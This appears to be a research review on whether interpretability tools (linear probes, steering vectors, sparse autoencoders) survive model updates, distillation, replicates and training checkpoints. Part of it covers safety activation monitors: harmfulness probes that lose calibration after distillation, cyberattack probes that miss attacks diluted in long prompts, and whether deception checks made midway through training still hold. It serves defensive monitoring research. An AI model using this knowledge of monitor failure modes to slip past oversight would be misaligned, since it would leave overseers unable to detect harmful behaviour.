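| Base model | Its probe on the base model | Same probe on the distilled model | New probe on the distilled model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

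On the instruction-tuned models, the rotation was between 17 and 34 degrees and the AUC changed by −0.006 to +0.027. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the AUC changes for all eight successors were between −0.015 and +0.053. The margins of error do not rule out an AUC loss of up to about 0.045.

Distillation rotated the harmfulness direction and 38 control directions by similar amounts. The control directions were based on unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Models trained by reinforcement learning alone had activations nearly identical to the base model's, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, so they could not be used to test whether a probe still works after a model's activations change.

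### Why a 30-degree rotation costs so little

Suppose that the safe and unsafe prompts form two equally wide, round clouds in activation space. Let $d'$ be the distance between their centres along the probe's direction, in units of the clouds' spread. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. A probe with an AUC of 0.93 has a $d'$ of 2.09. If the successor turns the line between the centres by 30 degrees and the probe stays put, the probe registers only the part of the separation that still lies along its own direction. That part is $\cos 30° = 0.87$ of the whole, so $d'$ falls to 1.81 and the AUC to 0.90.

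The measured losses were even smaller, partly because the successors separate the two classes slightly better than their base models do. In all eight cases, a new probe trained on the successor scored higher than the original probe did on the base model. The old probe therefore captures a smaller share of the separation in the successor, but that separation is larger.

The old probes also kept 88% to 98% of that separation on the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% that the angle predicts. Part of the rotation probably lies in directions that the probe ignores. For example, suppose a probe reads only the first of three coordinates, and the safety direction is (0.93, 0.37, 0) in the base model and (0.93, 0, 0.37) in the successor. The direction has turned by 30 degrees, but the probe loses nothing because the first coordinate is the same. This pattern is tentative because there are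 only four models and the margins of error are wide. The angle was also a poor predictor of the change in AUC.

### Updates that do break probes

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that ordinary fine-tuning often makes a probe unreliable. The experiments used two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, with probes for four properties at six layers. Some updates only quantized the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. Others used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. Duan tested 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and training sample:

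| Update | Combinations that lost at least 0.05 AUC | Combinations that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan's results and those for distillation largely agree on the prompts the two studies share, which come from XSTest. Overall, the results seem contradictory because distillation is usually a heavier intervention than LoRA. Of Duan's four probes, the one that used XSTest was the most durable. It lost at least 0.05 AUC in 7.9% of all combinations, and so in at most 12% of those with fine-tuning. The probe for personal data, such as names and addresses in a text, lost that much in 57% of all combinations, and so in more than 80% of those with fine-tuning.

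Much of the remaining difference may therefore come from the property being probed. Duan suggests that personal data is a fine-grained property that occupies weak directions, which fine-tuning easily displaces. Some of the fine-tuning also trained the models to remove personal data from text, which may have altered the representation that the probe reads. The choice of layer also matters, because Duan counted all six layers, while the distillation study used its training prompts to pick the best one.

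The updated model usually still contained the information even where the old probe failed. In a sample of 42 combinations, new probes trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan then tried to repair the old probes by fitting a map on unlabelled prompts. The map converts the updated model's activations into the old model's coordinates before the old probe is applied.

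In a smaller test, all 111 combinations that needed repair passed the lenient standard of recovering at least half of the lost AUC, and the typical repair recovered much more. For personal data, the best maps restored the AUC to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes worse, so the repair depends on a real correspondence between the two models.

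A team with many probes can also estimate which ones to check first. Duan trained predictors on facts known before the update, such as the layer, the type of update and how far apart the two classes lie. For a type of update absent from the training data, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple lookup table. For an unseen model the advantage was small, 0.67 versus 0.64.

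### Thresholds, wording and changes in the input

AUC measures only how a probe ranks prompts. If an update raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would flag more prompts. Something similar happened with the distilled models. At their default threshold, the original probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful when run on the original models, and 38% to 68% when run on the distilled ones. A team that reuses a probe on another model should therefore recalibrate its threshold, even if the AUC has not dropped.

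A probe can also carry over to another model because it detects little more than alarming words, which are the same for every model. To check this, the distillation study trained a classifier on the text alone. Its AUC on XSTest was 0.728, well below the 0.878 to 0.931 of the probes on their base models. On OR-Bench, the gap was smaller, between 0.03 and 0.20. Some of what transfers between models is therefore a response to wording, especially for Llama-3.1-8B, where the gap was smallest.

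Published evidence from commercial systems mostly concerns changes in the input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. A simple linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because the average dilutes a short harmful passage. The main tests keep the model fixed, so they do not measure how well a deployed probe works after Google updates the model.

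Kramár and colleagues found that a probe's performance also depends on its own random seed. They trained each probe design with 100 seeds and kept the seed that did best on validation data. Choosing the best seed lowered the test loss by a median of 0.003 compared with a typical seed, while the best design improved on the averaging linear probe by 0.039. A team that refits a probe after a model update can expect some variation from the new probe's seed, but the design matters far more.

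### The same information, used differently

A probe that still works shows that the model still represents a property, but the model may now use it differently. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with the assistants that developers had made from them by post-training. One task was to judge whether statements, some of them negated, were true. Linear probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly until post-training fixed their answers.

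Post-training had the opposite effect when the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training lowered the $d'$ of those answers by 0.34 on average. In a further experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to the fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became systematically wrong on chat messages, while probes on the text itself changed little. A team that uses a probe to predict a model's answers therefore needs to retest those predictions after each round of training, even if the probe still classifies the texts well.

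Laubrock also found that the token position a probe reads can matter. In the authorship task, from the middle layers on, the change in behaviour was in the activations at the question and answer positions, not those of the text. Duan's probes read the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, which comes after the user's text, whereas the distillation study averaged the last eight tokens of the bare prompt. This difference may be another reason Duan's probes were less durable.

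### Dictionaries on chat models

In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on base models and applied them to the corresponding chat models. They replaced a layer's activations in the chat model with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's next-token prediction performance remained. On Mistral-7B, the base model's SAE preserved 98.85%, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model itself. On the first version of Gemma 2B, however, the base model's SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

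In 2026, Andrey Galichin and colleagues tested newer pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. The base models' SAEs reconstructed the chat models' activations 7% to 8% worse than the base models' own activations. Most of the SAEs' features were still relevant in the chat models, but they responded to different inputs than before, a change the researchers call feature drift.

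An SAE feature is more sensitive to rotation than a probe because it switches off below a threshold. If a feature responds only when the activation along its direction exceeds 0.9, and a typical example reaches 1.0, then a 30-degree rotation lowers that example to 0.87 and the feature no longer responds. A probe along the same direction would still rank this example above one that fell from 0.5 to 0.43. Feature descriptions are usually based on the inputs that activate the feature, so good overall reconstruction is not enough to show that a description still holds.

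### Unchanged tools on independently trained models

Tools moved unchanged between models that share no weights generally fail. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic noted that their directions for detecting backdoors worked across models fine-tuned from the same base model, but not across base models. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Both models have residual streams with 4,096 coordinates, so the probes could be applied unchanged, but they did no better than guessing.

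Unrelated coordinates would produce this result. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 0.016$. At that cosine, by the formula above, a probe with an AUC of 0.93 would drop to about 0.51.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested SAE reuse on true replicates. These were nine Pythia models with 70 million weights, six layers and a 512-coordinate residual stream, each trained from its own seed. McCann trained an SAE on one model, applied it to the others and measured explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation. Explained variance was negative at every point from the end of the third layer onwards, so the SAE did worse than predicting the average. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.99 when McCann used Procrustes alignment to rotate the other model's activations before passing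 them to the SAE.

The fitted rotations looked completely random. For any rotation $R$ in $d$ dimensions, its distance from the identity matrix $I$, which leaves everything in place, is

$$\lVert R - I\rVert_F = \sqrt{2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(R)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a random rotation this sum is close to zero, so with $d = 512$ the distance should be about $\sqrt{1024} = 32$. McCann measured an average of 31.99. The eigenvalues of the rotations also matched those of random ones.

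Neither test is conclusive. A rotation that moves every coordinate one place along has a trace of zero and evenly spread eigenvalues, so it would pass both. McCann checked for such reorderings separately and found that the best one was only about 7% closer to the fitted rotation than the identity was, which is what chance would give. The fit must also assign a rotation to directions in which the activations hardly vary. Noise largely determines the result there, so some of the apparent randomness may come from the fitting.

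### A match that a random rotation should rule out

McCann also reports a result that seems incompatible with random rotations. When each of two replicates had its own SAE, at least 98% of the decoder directions at intermediate layers matched a direction in the other SAE with a cosine above 0.5. The cosine of the best match averaged between 0.91 and 0.93. McCann concludes that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated frame.

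If one model's activations are a random rotation of the other's, the directions that an SAE needs to reconstruct them must be rotated too. In 512 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.044. With 4,096 features, the best match for a given direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.16. A cosine of 0.5 is more than eleven standard deviations from zero, so hardly any feature should have a match that close.

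The decoder directions most likely agree for a reason unrelated to the models. If every SAE started from the same random weights and training moved each direction only slightly, the directions would still match at the end. For example, if two copies of a direction drift independently until each has a cosine of 0.96 with their common starting point (about 16 degrees away), their cosine with each other is about $0.96^2 = 0.92$, which is the average McCann measured.

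McCann does not state how the SAEs were initialized, so this remains a hypothesis, but other evidence supports it. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds shared only 42% of their features, though by a stricter standard. It would be odd for SAEs of different models to agree far better. Paulo and Belrose also learned that one public collection of dictionaries had been trained with a shared SAE seed. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) compared SAE directions before and after training. They excluded dead features, which never activate, because their cosines were clustered around 1, meaning they had barely changed. If two SAEs shared a seed, such features would match almost perfectly, whichever models the SAEs were trained on.

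The match fell to 62% at the last layer, which fits the hypothesis only if training moved the directions further there. Retraining the SAEs with a different seed for each model would settle whether the hypothesis is right. If it is, the match should almost vanish until the models are aligned.

A high reconstruction score after rotation may show only that the two models' broad patterns of variation line up. In a much smaller model that McCann trained to check nested brackets, the SAEs explained 94% to 98% of the variance of pure noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. McCann's comparison of individual features is more informative, and it shows that rotation recovers a good deal of the correspondence between replicates, but far from all of it. After rotation, the activations of a feature in two Pythia replicates had an average correlation of 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the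 layer, up from almost zero. Between 15% and 51% of features exceeded a correlation of 0.5.

McCann also moved steering vectors for sentiment, names and large numbers from one Pythia replicate to the others without rotating them. The vectors changed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but measured only the KL divergence between outputs with and without steering, so the result shows that the predictions changed a lot and not in which direction. McCann recommends rotating vectors before moving them, but the reported Pythia experiment didn't test this.

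### Learned linear maps

A rotation works only between residual streams of the same width, and it cannot correct for stretching. Chen and colleagues used a more flexible map that multiplies one model's activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector. They trained a map in each direction between small and large models of the same family, using ordinary text. In the stitching test, they fed mapped activations from GPT-2 small into the later layers of GPT-2 medium. The combined network had a loss of 3.08, about the same as the small model's 3.07 but worse than the medium model's 2.77.

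The maps can move a whole SAE from A to B. An activation from B first passes through the map to A, then through A's SAE, and finally through the map back to B. The encoder and the maps are all linear apart from constants, so the three steps merge into a new SAE for B. If $P_\downarrow$ is the matrix that takes B's activations to A and $P_\uparrow$ the one that takes A's to B, the new encoder and decoder are

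$$W_e' = P_\downarrow W_e, \qquad W_d' = W_d P_\uparrow.$$

The moved SAE was clearly worse than one trained on B. This is partly unavoidable, because features from a model with 512 coordinates can span at most 512 dimensions of a wider model. But training that started from the moved SAE reached about 90% explained variance on Pythia-160M with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch, including the computation for the maps.

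Probes moved from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger one. Steering vectors transferred less reliably. When Chen and colleagues moved vectors that make a model answer in another language between two Gemma-2 models, the vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probes and steering vectors on equal terms, using chat models of 8 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fitted linear maps between models on 12,800 neutral texts. A probe and a steering vector need different maps. Suppose model B's first coordinate is always twice model A's, and their second coordinates are equal. A steering vector moves the activations, so (1, 1) in A becomes (2, 1) in B. A probe with weights (1, 1) adds A's two coordinates,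 so its weights must become (0.5, 1) to give the same score on B. In general, the map from A to B converts a steering vector, while the transpose of the map from B to A converts a probe's weights. The two rules give the same result when the map is a pure rotation.

Sadeghi and Becker moved probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between all pairs of models. The probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Where that probe has an AUC of 0.97, this means an AUC between 0.88 and 0.93. The steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vector, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of this gap arises because AUC changes little near its maximum. Measured by $d'$, the probes kept 65% to 79% and still did better than the steering vectors in 9 of 12 comparisons. The maps between models may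 account for some of the steering loss, since they fitted the test texts less well than neutral text.

Even within one model, the best probe is often a poor steering vector. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe shifted the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference between the class averages, with the same side effects on unrelated text. So even if a probe transfers to another model, steering along the same direction may not work.

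### Coordinates relative to shared examples

Bakker and Louizos describe each input by its angles to a fixed set of 300 or 600 example inputs, called anchors, and train the probe on these angles, so they don't need to fit a map between models. Suppose a model gives two anchors the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new input (0.8, 0.6). The input's angles to the anchors are 37 and 53 degrees. If another model's activations are the same but rotated by a quarter turn, the anchors move to (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the input to (−0.6, 0.8), but the angles are still 37 and 53 degrees, so the probe can stay the same. Reusing the probe only requires running the anchors through the new model once, without labels.

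To handle models of different depths, Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one long vector before they compute the angles. They chose each source probe by how well it worked on the other models in the pool, without using labels from the target model. The table gives the average share of above-chance AUC that the moved probes kept, compared with anchor-based probes trained on the target model itself:

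| What the probe predicts | Share kept |
|---|---|
| Which answer the model will choose in a quiz | 99.1% |
| Which answer is correct | 90.7% |
| Whether the model's reply is unsafe | 85.0% |
| Whether a mathematical solution will turn out correct | 88.1% |

Some transfers failed completely, which the averages don't show. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, every probe moved to Llama-3.2-3B performed close to chance, although a probe trained on that model worked well. Probes for mathematical correctness reached an AUC of only 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 0.79 for a probe trained on it. In both cases the information was present, but its relation to the anchors was different. Losses were also larger when the probes had to keep false alarms below 10%. A team without labels from the new model could not directly detect such a failure.

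Model quality seems to matter, since probes in the quiz tasks transferred less well to models that often answered wrongly. On one quiz, a probe from a Llama model with 1 billion weights scored 0.948 on a Llama model with 70 billion, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model, while transfer in the other direction was near chance. Anchors can also help when probes are reused on later versions of the same model. When Bakker and Louizos repeated Duan's kind of test on two Qwen2.5 models, anchor-based probes worked better than ordinary ones after quantization and fine-tuning.

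### Which tools carry over

Among the experiments on independently trained models, only McCann's used replicates. The others used models of different sizes or from different developers, which are probably harder cases, so their results may understate how well a probe, steering vector or dictionary would work on a replicate.

| Tool | New model | Unchanged | After alignment without labels | When to refit |
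|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Successor | Often works, but fine-tuning can break it, especially for personal data | Worked in all 111 cases that needed repair | If a labelled test still shows a loss; always reset the threshold |
| Linear probe | Replicate or other independent model | Fails, at the level of guessing | Usually keeps 80% or more of above-chance AUC, with some complete failures | If a labelled test shows a failure |
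| Steering vector | Successor | No direct test in these studies | No direct test in these studies | If a test of behaviour fails |
| Steering vector | Replicate or other independent model | Disturbs the output unpredictably | Keeps 44% to 93% of its effect between model families; untested on replicates | Often, because the loss varies widely |
| SAE | Successor | Often reconstructs well, but features may respond to different inputs | No direct test in these studies | If reconstruction is poor, as on the first Gemma 2B |
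| SAE | Replicate or other independent model | Fails, often worse than predicting the average | Reconstruction recovers between replicates, but many features still respond differently | Usually; the moved SAE is a cheaper starting point |

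## One training run followed through its checkpoints

Each checkpoint in a pretraining run develops from the one before it, so researchers can compare checkpoints to see when a representation forms, how long it lasts and whether a tool made at one step still works at later steps. Most of this research uses the Pythia language models, which were trained for 143,000 steps.

### One dictionary for all checkpoints

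Researchers can follow features by training a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each checkpoint and matching the results, but SAEs can differ even when trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of features matched between two SAEs of one layer. If every feature had only that chance of matching in each comparison, 1.3% would survive five comparisons in a row, even if the model never changed. Some features recur far more reliably than others, so real losses would be less uniform, but a researcher could still mistake differences between SAEs for changes in the model.

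A crosscoder avoids the matching by learning one dictionary for all checkpoints together. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, adapted the method to pretraining. They ran the same text through every checkpoint and recorded the activations $a^\theta(x)$ of each checkpoint $\theta$ on each token $x$. The crosscoder combines these activations into one shared code, then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations with a separate decoder:

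$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W_{\text{enc}}^\theta a^\theta(x)+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat a^\theta(x)=W_{\text{dec}}^\theta f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}^\theta.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero, so only a few features are active on any token. Feature 17 has the same index at every checkpoint, but its direction can change because each checkpoint has its own decoder.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows with each feature's activation multiplied by the length of its decoder direction. Suppose a feature has the value 1 on plural nouns and 0 elsewhere. Plural nouns shift the activations by a vector of length 2 in a late checkpoint but make no difference in an early one. A decoder direction of length $r$ for the early checkpoint would add $r^2$ to the error on every plural noun and incur the penalty, so training shrinks it to zero. For the late checkpoint,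 the penalty keeps the length just under 2. The length of the decoder direction, called the decoder norm, therefore indicates how strongly a feature is present at each checkpoint.

Ge and colleagues checked this interpretation by training linear probes on each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active. The probes' error and the decoder norm had an average correlation of −0.87, so features with a high norm were indeed easier to detect.

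Because the checkpoints share one code, each crosscoder feature responds to much the same inputs throughout training. If a model extends an English feature to other languages, the crosscoder may show this as one feature fading and another growing. Computing the code also requires activations from every checkpoint, so an auditor has to retrain the crosscoder to add a new checkpoint.

### When features form and how long they last

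Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each model. Some features already existed in the randomly initialized network, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000. At about the same time, most features turned to directions nearly perpendicular to their old ones. After that they rotated slowly, and their final directions still resembled those from just after the turn. The decoders for all checkpoints started from the same random weights, which may have made directions at different checkpoints look more alike than they were, but this cannot explain the sharp turn.

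Most of the features that formed during training were present in more than 60% of the checkpoints. This is close to the maximum, because a feature that first appeared at step 1,000 could be present in at most 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%.

Simpler features tended to form first. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The order has many exceptions, however. When a language model rated the complexity of 100 features, the correlation between complexity and the time of peak strength was only 0.31. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) also reports clear thresholds in training time and model size at which interpretable features emerge.

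Before step 1,000, the model mainly learns how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur, according to Ge and colleagues. This is consistent with Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that models with different seeds made increasingly similar predictions during an early phase of training.

### A small group of lasting features

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs on seven checkpoints and matched features across them when their activations had a correlation of at least 0.5. Among thousands of active features, 51 in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M lasted through at least four of the six checkpoints after initialization. By step 1,000, 73% of these lasting features were already present in Pythia-160M and 59% in Pythia-410M.

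Features that responded to a wide range of tokens were much more likely to last. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. Some of this gap probably comes from the SAEs, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that rarely active features are also the least likely to reappear when an SAE is retrained on the same model.

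Stecher and colleagues could partly predict at step 1,000 which features would last. Their classifier had an AUC of about 0.80, but only 4 of its top 37 candidates in Pythia-160M were correct. That is nine times better than chance and could narrow an auditor's search.

The lasting features, as a group, contribute to the model's performance. Removing all 51 from Pythia-160M raised the loss by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for a similar number of equally prominent features that had not lasted. The margins of error for these two figures overlap, but the gap was clear in Pythia-410M, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14. In Pythia-160M, almost all of the increase came from removing 19 features, many of which respond to broken characters or fragments of foreign scripts. Removing the other 32, which have clearer meanings, had no measurable effect. The features that are easiest to follow may therefore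 not be the ones an auditor cares about.

A feature can also keep its meaning while its direction changes. The lasting features already responded to much the same tokens at step 1,000 as at the end, but their decoder directions were almost unrelated to the final ones. Giving these features their step-1,000 directions in the finished Pythia-160M raised the loss by 0.96, about as much as removing them. Using separate SAEs may exaggerate the change in direction, but Ge and colleagues used a shared dictionary and also found a sharp turn at about the same time. A probe or steering vector from the first 1% of training would therefore probably need refitting, even if the feature it targets survived.

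### Linguistic features that fade, return or merge

Features can also become more or less important while performance stays the same. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied this in *Crosscoding Through Time*, using crosscoders for three checkpoints at a time. For the Pythia model with a billion weights, they used checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, or about steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000. The model's accuracy on subject–verb agreement ("the keys are", not "the keys is") rose from near chance to above 90% by the second checkpoint and then stayed level.

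For each feature $i$ and checkpoint $c$, they estimated the indirect effect $\mathrm{IE}_i^c$, meaning how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if the feature were set to zero. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect:

$$\text{share}_i^c=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^c|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}|}.$$

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
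|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for whole grammatical classes tended to replace features for particular words and endings. Much of this happened after accuracy had levelled off, so a stable benchmark score is weak evidence that a model still solves a task in the same way. A few features, such as the one for "woman", mattered early and late but much less in between. However, the shares measure importance for only one task, so the feature for compound nouns may still exist at the end of training without affecting the choice of verb.

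Bayazit and colleagues also studied BLOOM, a multilingual model, after 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens of training. Several early features, such as one for English main verbs, worked in only one language. The researchers counted how many of the ten features most important for agreement were the same in different languages. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap dipped slightly at the middle checkpoint and then rose well above its early level. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the features Hindi did share concerned punctuation.

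The researchers interpret this as separate features merging into multilingual ones. However, the crosscoder shows only that features for single languages lose importance while shared ones gain it, and a shared feature may have formed independently. Some shared features did not need to merge during this period. For example, one for relative pronouns in five languages was about equally important at all three checkpoints.

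### Hidden states ahead of outputs

A model may represent something before its outputs reveal it. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, traced one cause to the unembedding, the final matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for each token. If $h$ is the hidden state and $w_v$ the matrix row for token $v$, the score is $h\cdot w_v$. If these become $h'$ and $w_v'$ at a later checkpoint, the score changes by

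$$(h'-h)\cdot w_v+h'\cdot(w_v'-w_v).$$

A better answer can therefore come from a better hidden state, a better unembedding or both.

He et al. trained crosscoders on the rows of the unembedding matrix instead of on activations, so they needed only the saved weights. In three Pythia models, the unembedding changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. By then, new linear probes on the rows of Pythia-160M's matrix could recognise all 35 word categories tested, such as nouns for animals. In OLMo-2-7B, a model from another family, the largest change came 1% to 3% of the way through training, but it did not stand out clearly from chance.

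By step 512, a linear probe on Pythia-6.9B's hidden states could classify the subject of a sentence as singular or plural almost perfectly, while the model's verb predictions were still at chance. An auditor who tested only the outputs would have concluded that the model had not yet learned the distinction.

The learning rate of the unembedding affects this timing. He and colleagues trained three small models that differed only in this rate. A higher rate made the unembedding develop earlier and closed the gap between hidden states and outputs sooner, but the final losses differed by at most 0.06. Each setting had only one run, so this is modest evidence that the timing of development can change while the final loss stays similar.

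These experiments also show how much a feature's apparent lifetime depends on the crosscoder. The share of Pythia-160M's unembedding features classed as persistent ranged from under 1% to 83% as the penalty on active features increased. In the billion-weight Pythia model, 24% of features seemed to peak early and fade, but only 0.02% did so when the crosscoder left out the checkpoints before step 256. The timing of the main change varied much less, falling in the same period for 20 of 21 crosscoders. The same caution applies to lifetimes measured from activations, including those of Ge and colleagues.

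### A late collapse that the loss did not reveal

Most of the large changes came early, but Stecher and colleagues found an exception in the last layer of Pythia-160M. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active SAE features there fell from 612 to 39, while the model's loss continued to improve. An SAE trained on ten times as much data had only 38 active features at the end, so too little SAE training did not cause the drop. The layer's largest activations, which are measured without an SAE, also fell from 108 to 15.

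Pythia-410M showed no such collapse in its last layer, so the collapse may be specific to one small model. Even so, an SAE-based audit of the collapsed layer at step 80,000 would have been out of date by step 120,000, and the change would not have been visible in the loss.

### Probes that predict success at later checkpoints

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a probe trained at one checkpoint works at later ones. Each probe uses only the hidden states that a question produces, before the model writes an answer, to predict how likely the model is to answer correctly. The training label for each question is the share of eight sampled answers that were correct.

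The two main designs compared were the submodel probe, a small transformer that reads the hidden states of every layer, and the LoRA probe, which adds small trainable matrices to the language model itself. The table gives the average AUC on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code for OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion weights. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a question the model usually gets right above one it usually gets wrong.

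| Probe, trained at step 200,000 | AUC at step 200,000 | AUC at the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Submodel | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| LoRA | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The submodel probe's performance barely dropped, and a submodel probe trained at step 1,400,000 scored only slightly higher on the last checkpoint, at 0.78. Liu and colleagues suggest that the LoRA probe failed because it had learned corrections to particular weights, which continued to change. A submodel probe also transferred well on Apertus, a model from another developer, where its AUC fell only from 0.78 at step 400,000 to 0.74 at step 2,627,000.

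Part of this success may have little to do with stable representations. A question that is hard for the model at step 200,000 is usually still hard at the end, so a probe that mainly recognised difficult questions would also transfer well. An experiment with damaged models fits this explanation. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the weights of one checkpoint, which lowered its actual average score from 0.50 to 0.29. The probe still ranked the questions almost as well as before, with its AUC falling from 0.79 to 0.76, but it badly underestimated the drop in score, predicting a fall only from 0.52 to 0.46.

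The results also provide little evidence about ordinary linear probes, which performed poorly on this task even at the checkpoint they were trained on, with an AUC of 0.58. The earliest OLMo 3 probe came from a checkpoint about one seventh of the way through training, long after the early period when Pythia's features changed most.

### The path-dependence hypothesis

Whether early findings remain valid is part of a wider debate among alignment researchers about path dependence, the degree to which a finished model depends on the route its training took. One hypothesis is that training processes lie on a scale from strong to weak path dependence, and that several properties vary together along it:

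| | Strong path dependence | Weak path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments midway through training | Usually still hold for the final model | Later reorganisation makes them out of date |
| Early circuits (groups of parts that do a task together) | Survive and influence what forms later | Give way to better solutions |
| Repeated runs | Can differ after small changes in training | End up much the same |

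The argument for strong path dependence is that once a circuit lowers the loss, there is less pressure for an alternative to form. If path dependence is weak, a better solution eventually forms regardless of which circuit came first. This matters for safety because a developer may find it easier to check a model for deception midway through training, when it is less capable, but the check is useful only if its result still holds after further training.

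Induction heads form suddenly and at about the same point in training across many model sizes and designs, although the timing seems to depend on how a model represents token positions. Critics of strong path dependence cite this regularity. It is good evidence that the same ability emerges on a similar schedule in different runs, but not that it consists of the same parts. In modular addition, for example, two networks can both represent numbers on circles and still have no matching features. In Pythia-6.9B, the individual induction features also appeared over a much longer period than a single sudden transition would suggest.

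Another objection to strong path dependence is that repeated runs usually perform equally well, which suggests that the course of training hardly matters. Defenders cite an experiment with a small two-layer network trained on toy data. Penalizing the size of its weights during only the first 100 or so steps changed its boundary between two classes, and the difference persisted for at least 5,000 further steps. A training recipe could therefore give nearly the same result for every random seed and still be sensitive to a deliberate early change. The two sides disagree partly about whether to call this path dependence. Random variation matters most to someone who wants to reuse a finding on a replicate, while a developer who wants to steer training also needs to know the effect of deliberate changes.

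### How the predictions fare

Whether a midway assessment stays accurate depends on when it takes place. In Pythia, almost any description of a feature's direction from before step 1,000 soon becomes useless, as weak path dependence predicts. Most features that form later persist, and the submodel probes succeed, both of which fit strong path dependence. The collapse in Pythia-160M and the grammatical features that gained importance after accuracy levelled off are exceptions, so a midway assessment still needs repeating.

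Many features of the randomly initialized network fade during training, but many features present around step 1,000 last almost to the end. A single run can therefore look weakly path-dependent at first and strongly path-dependent later, which makes it hard to give the run one overall rating for path dependence.

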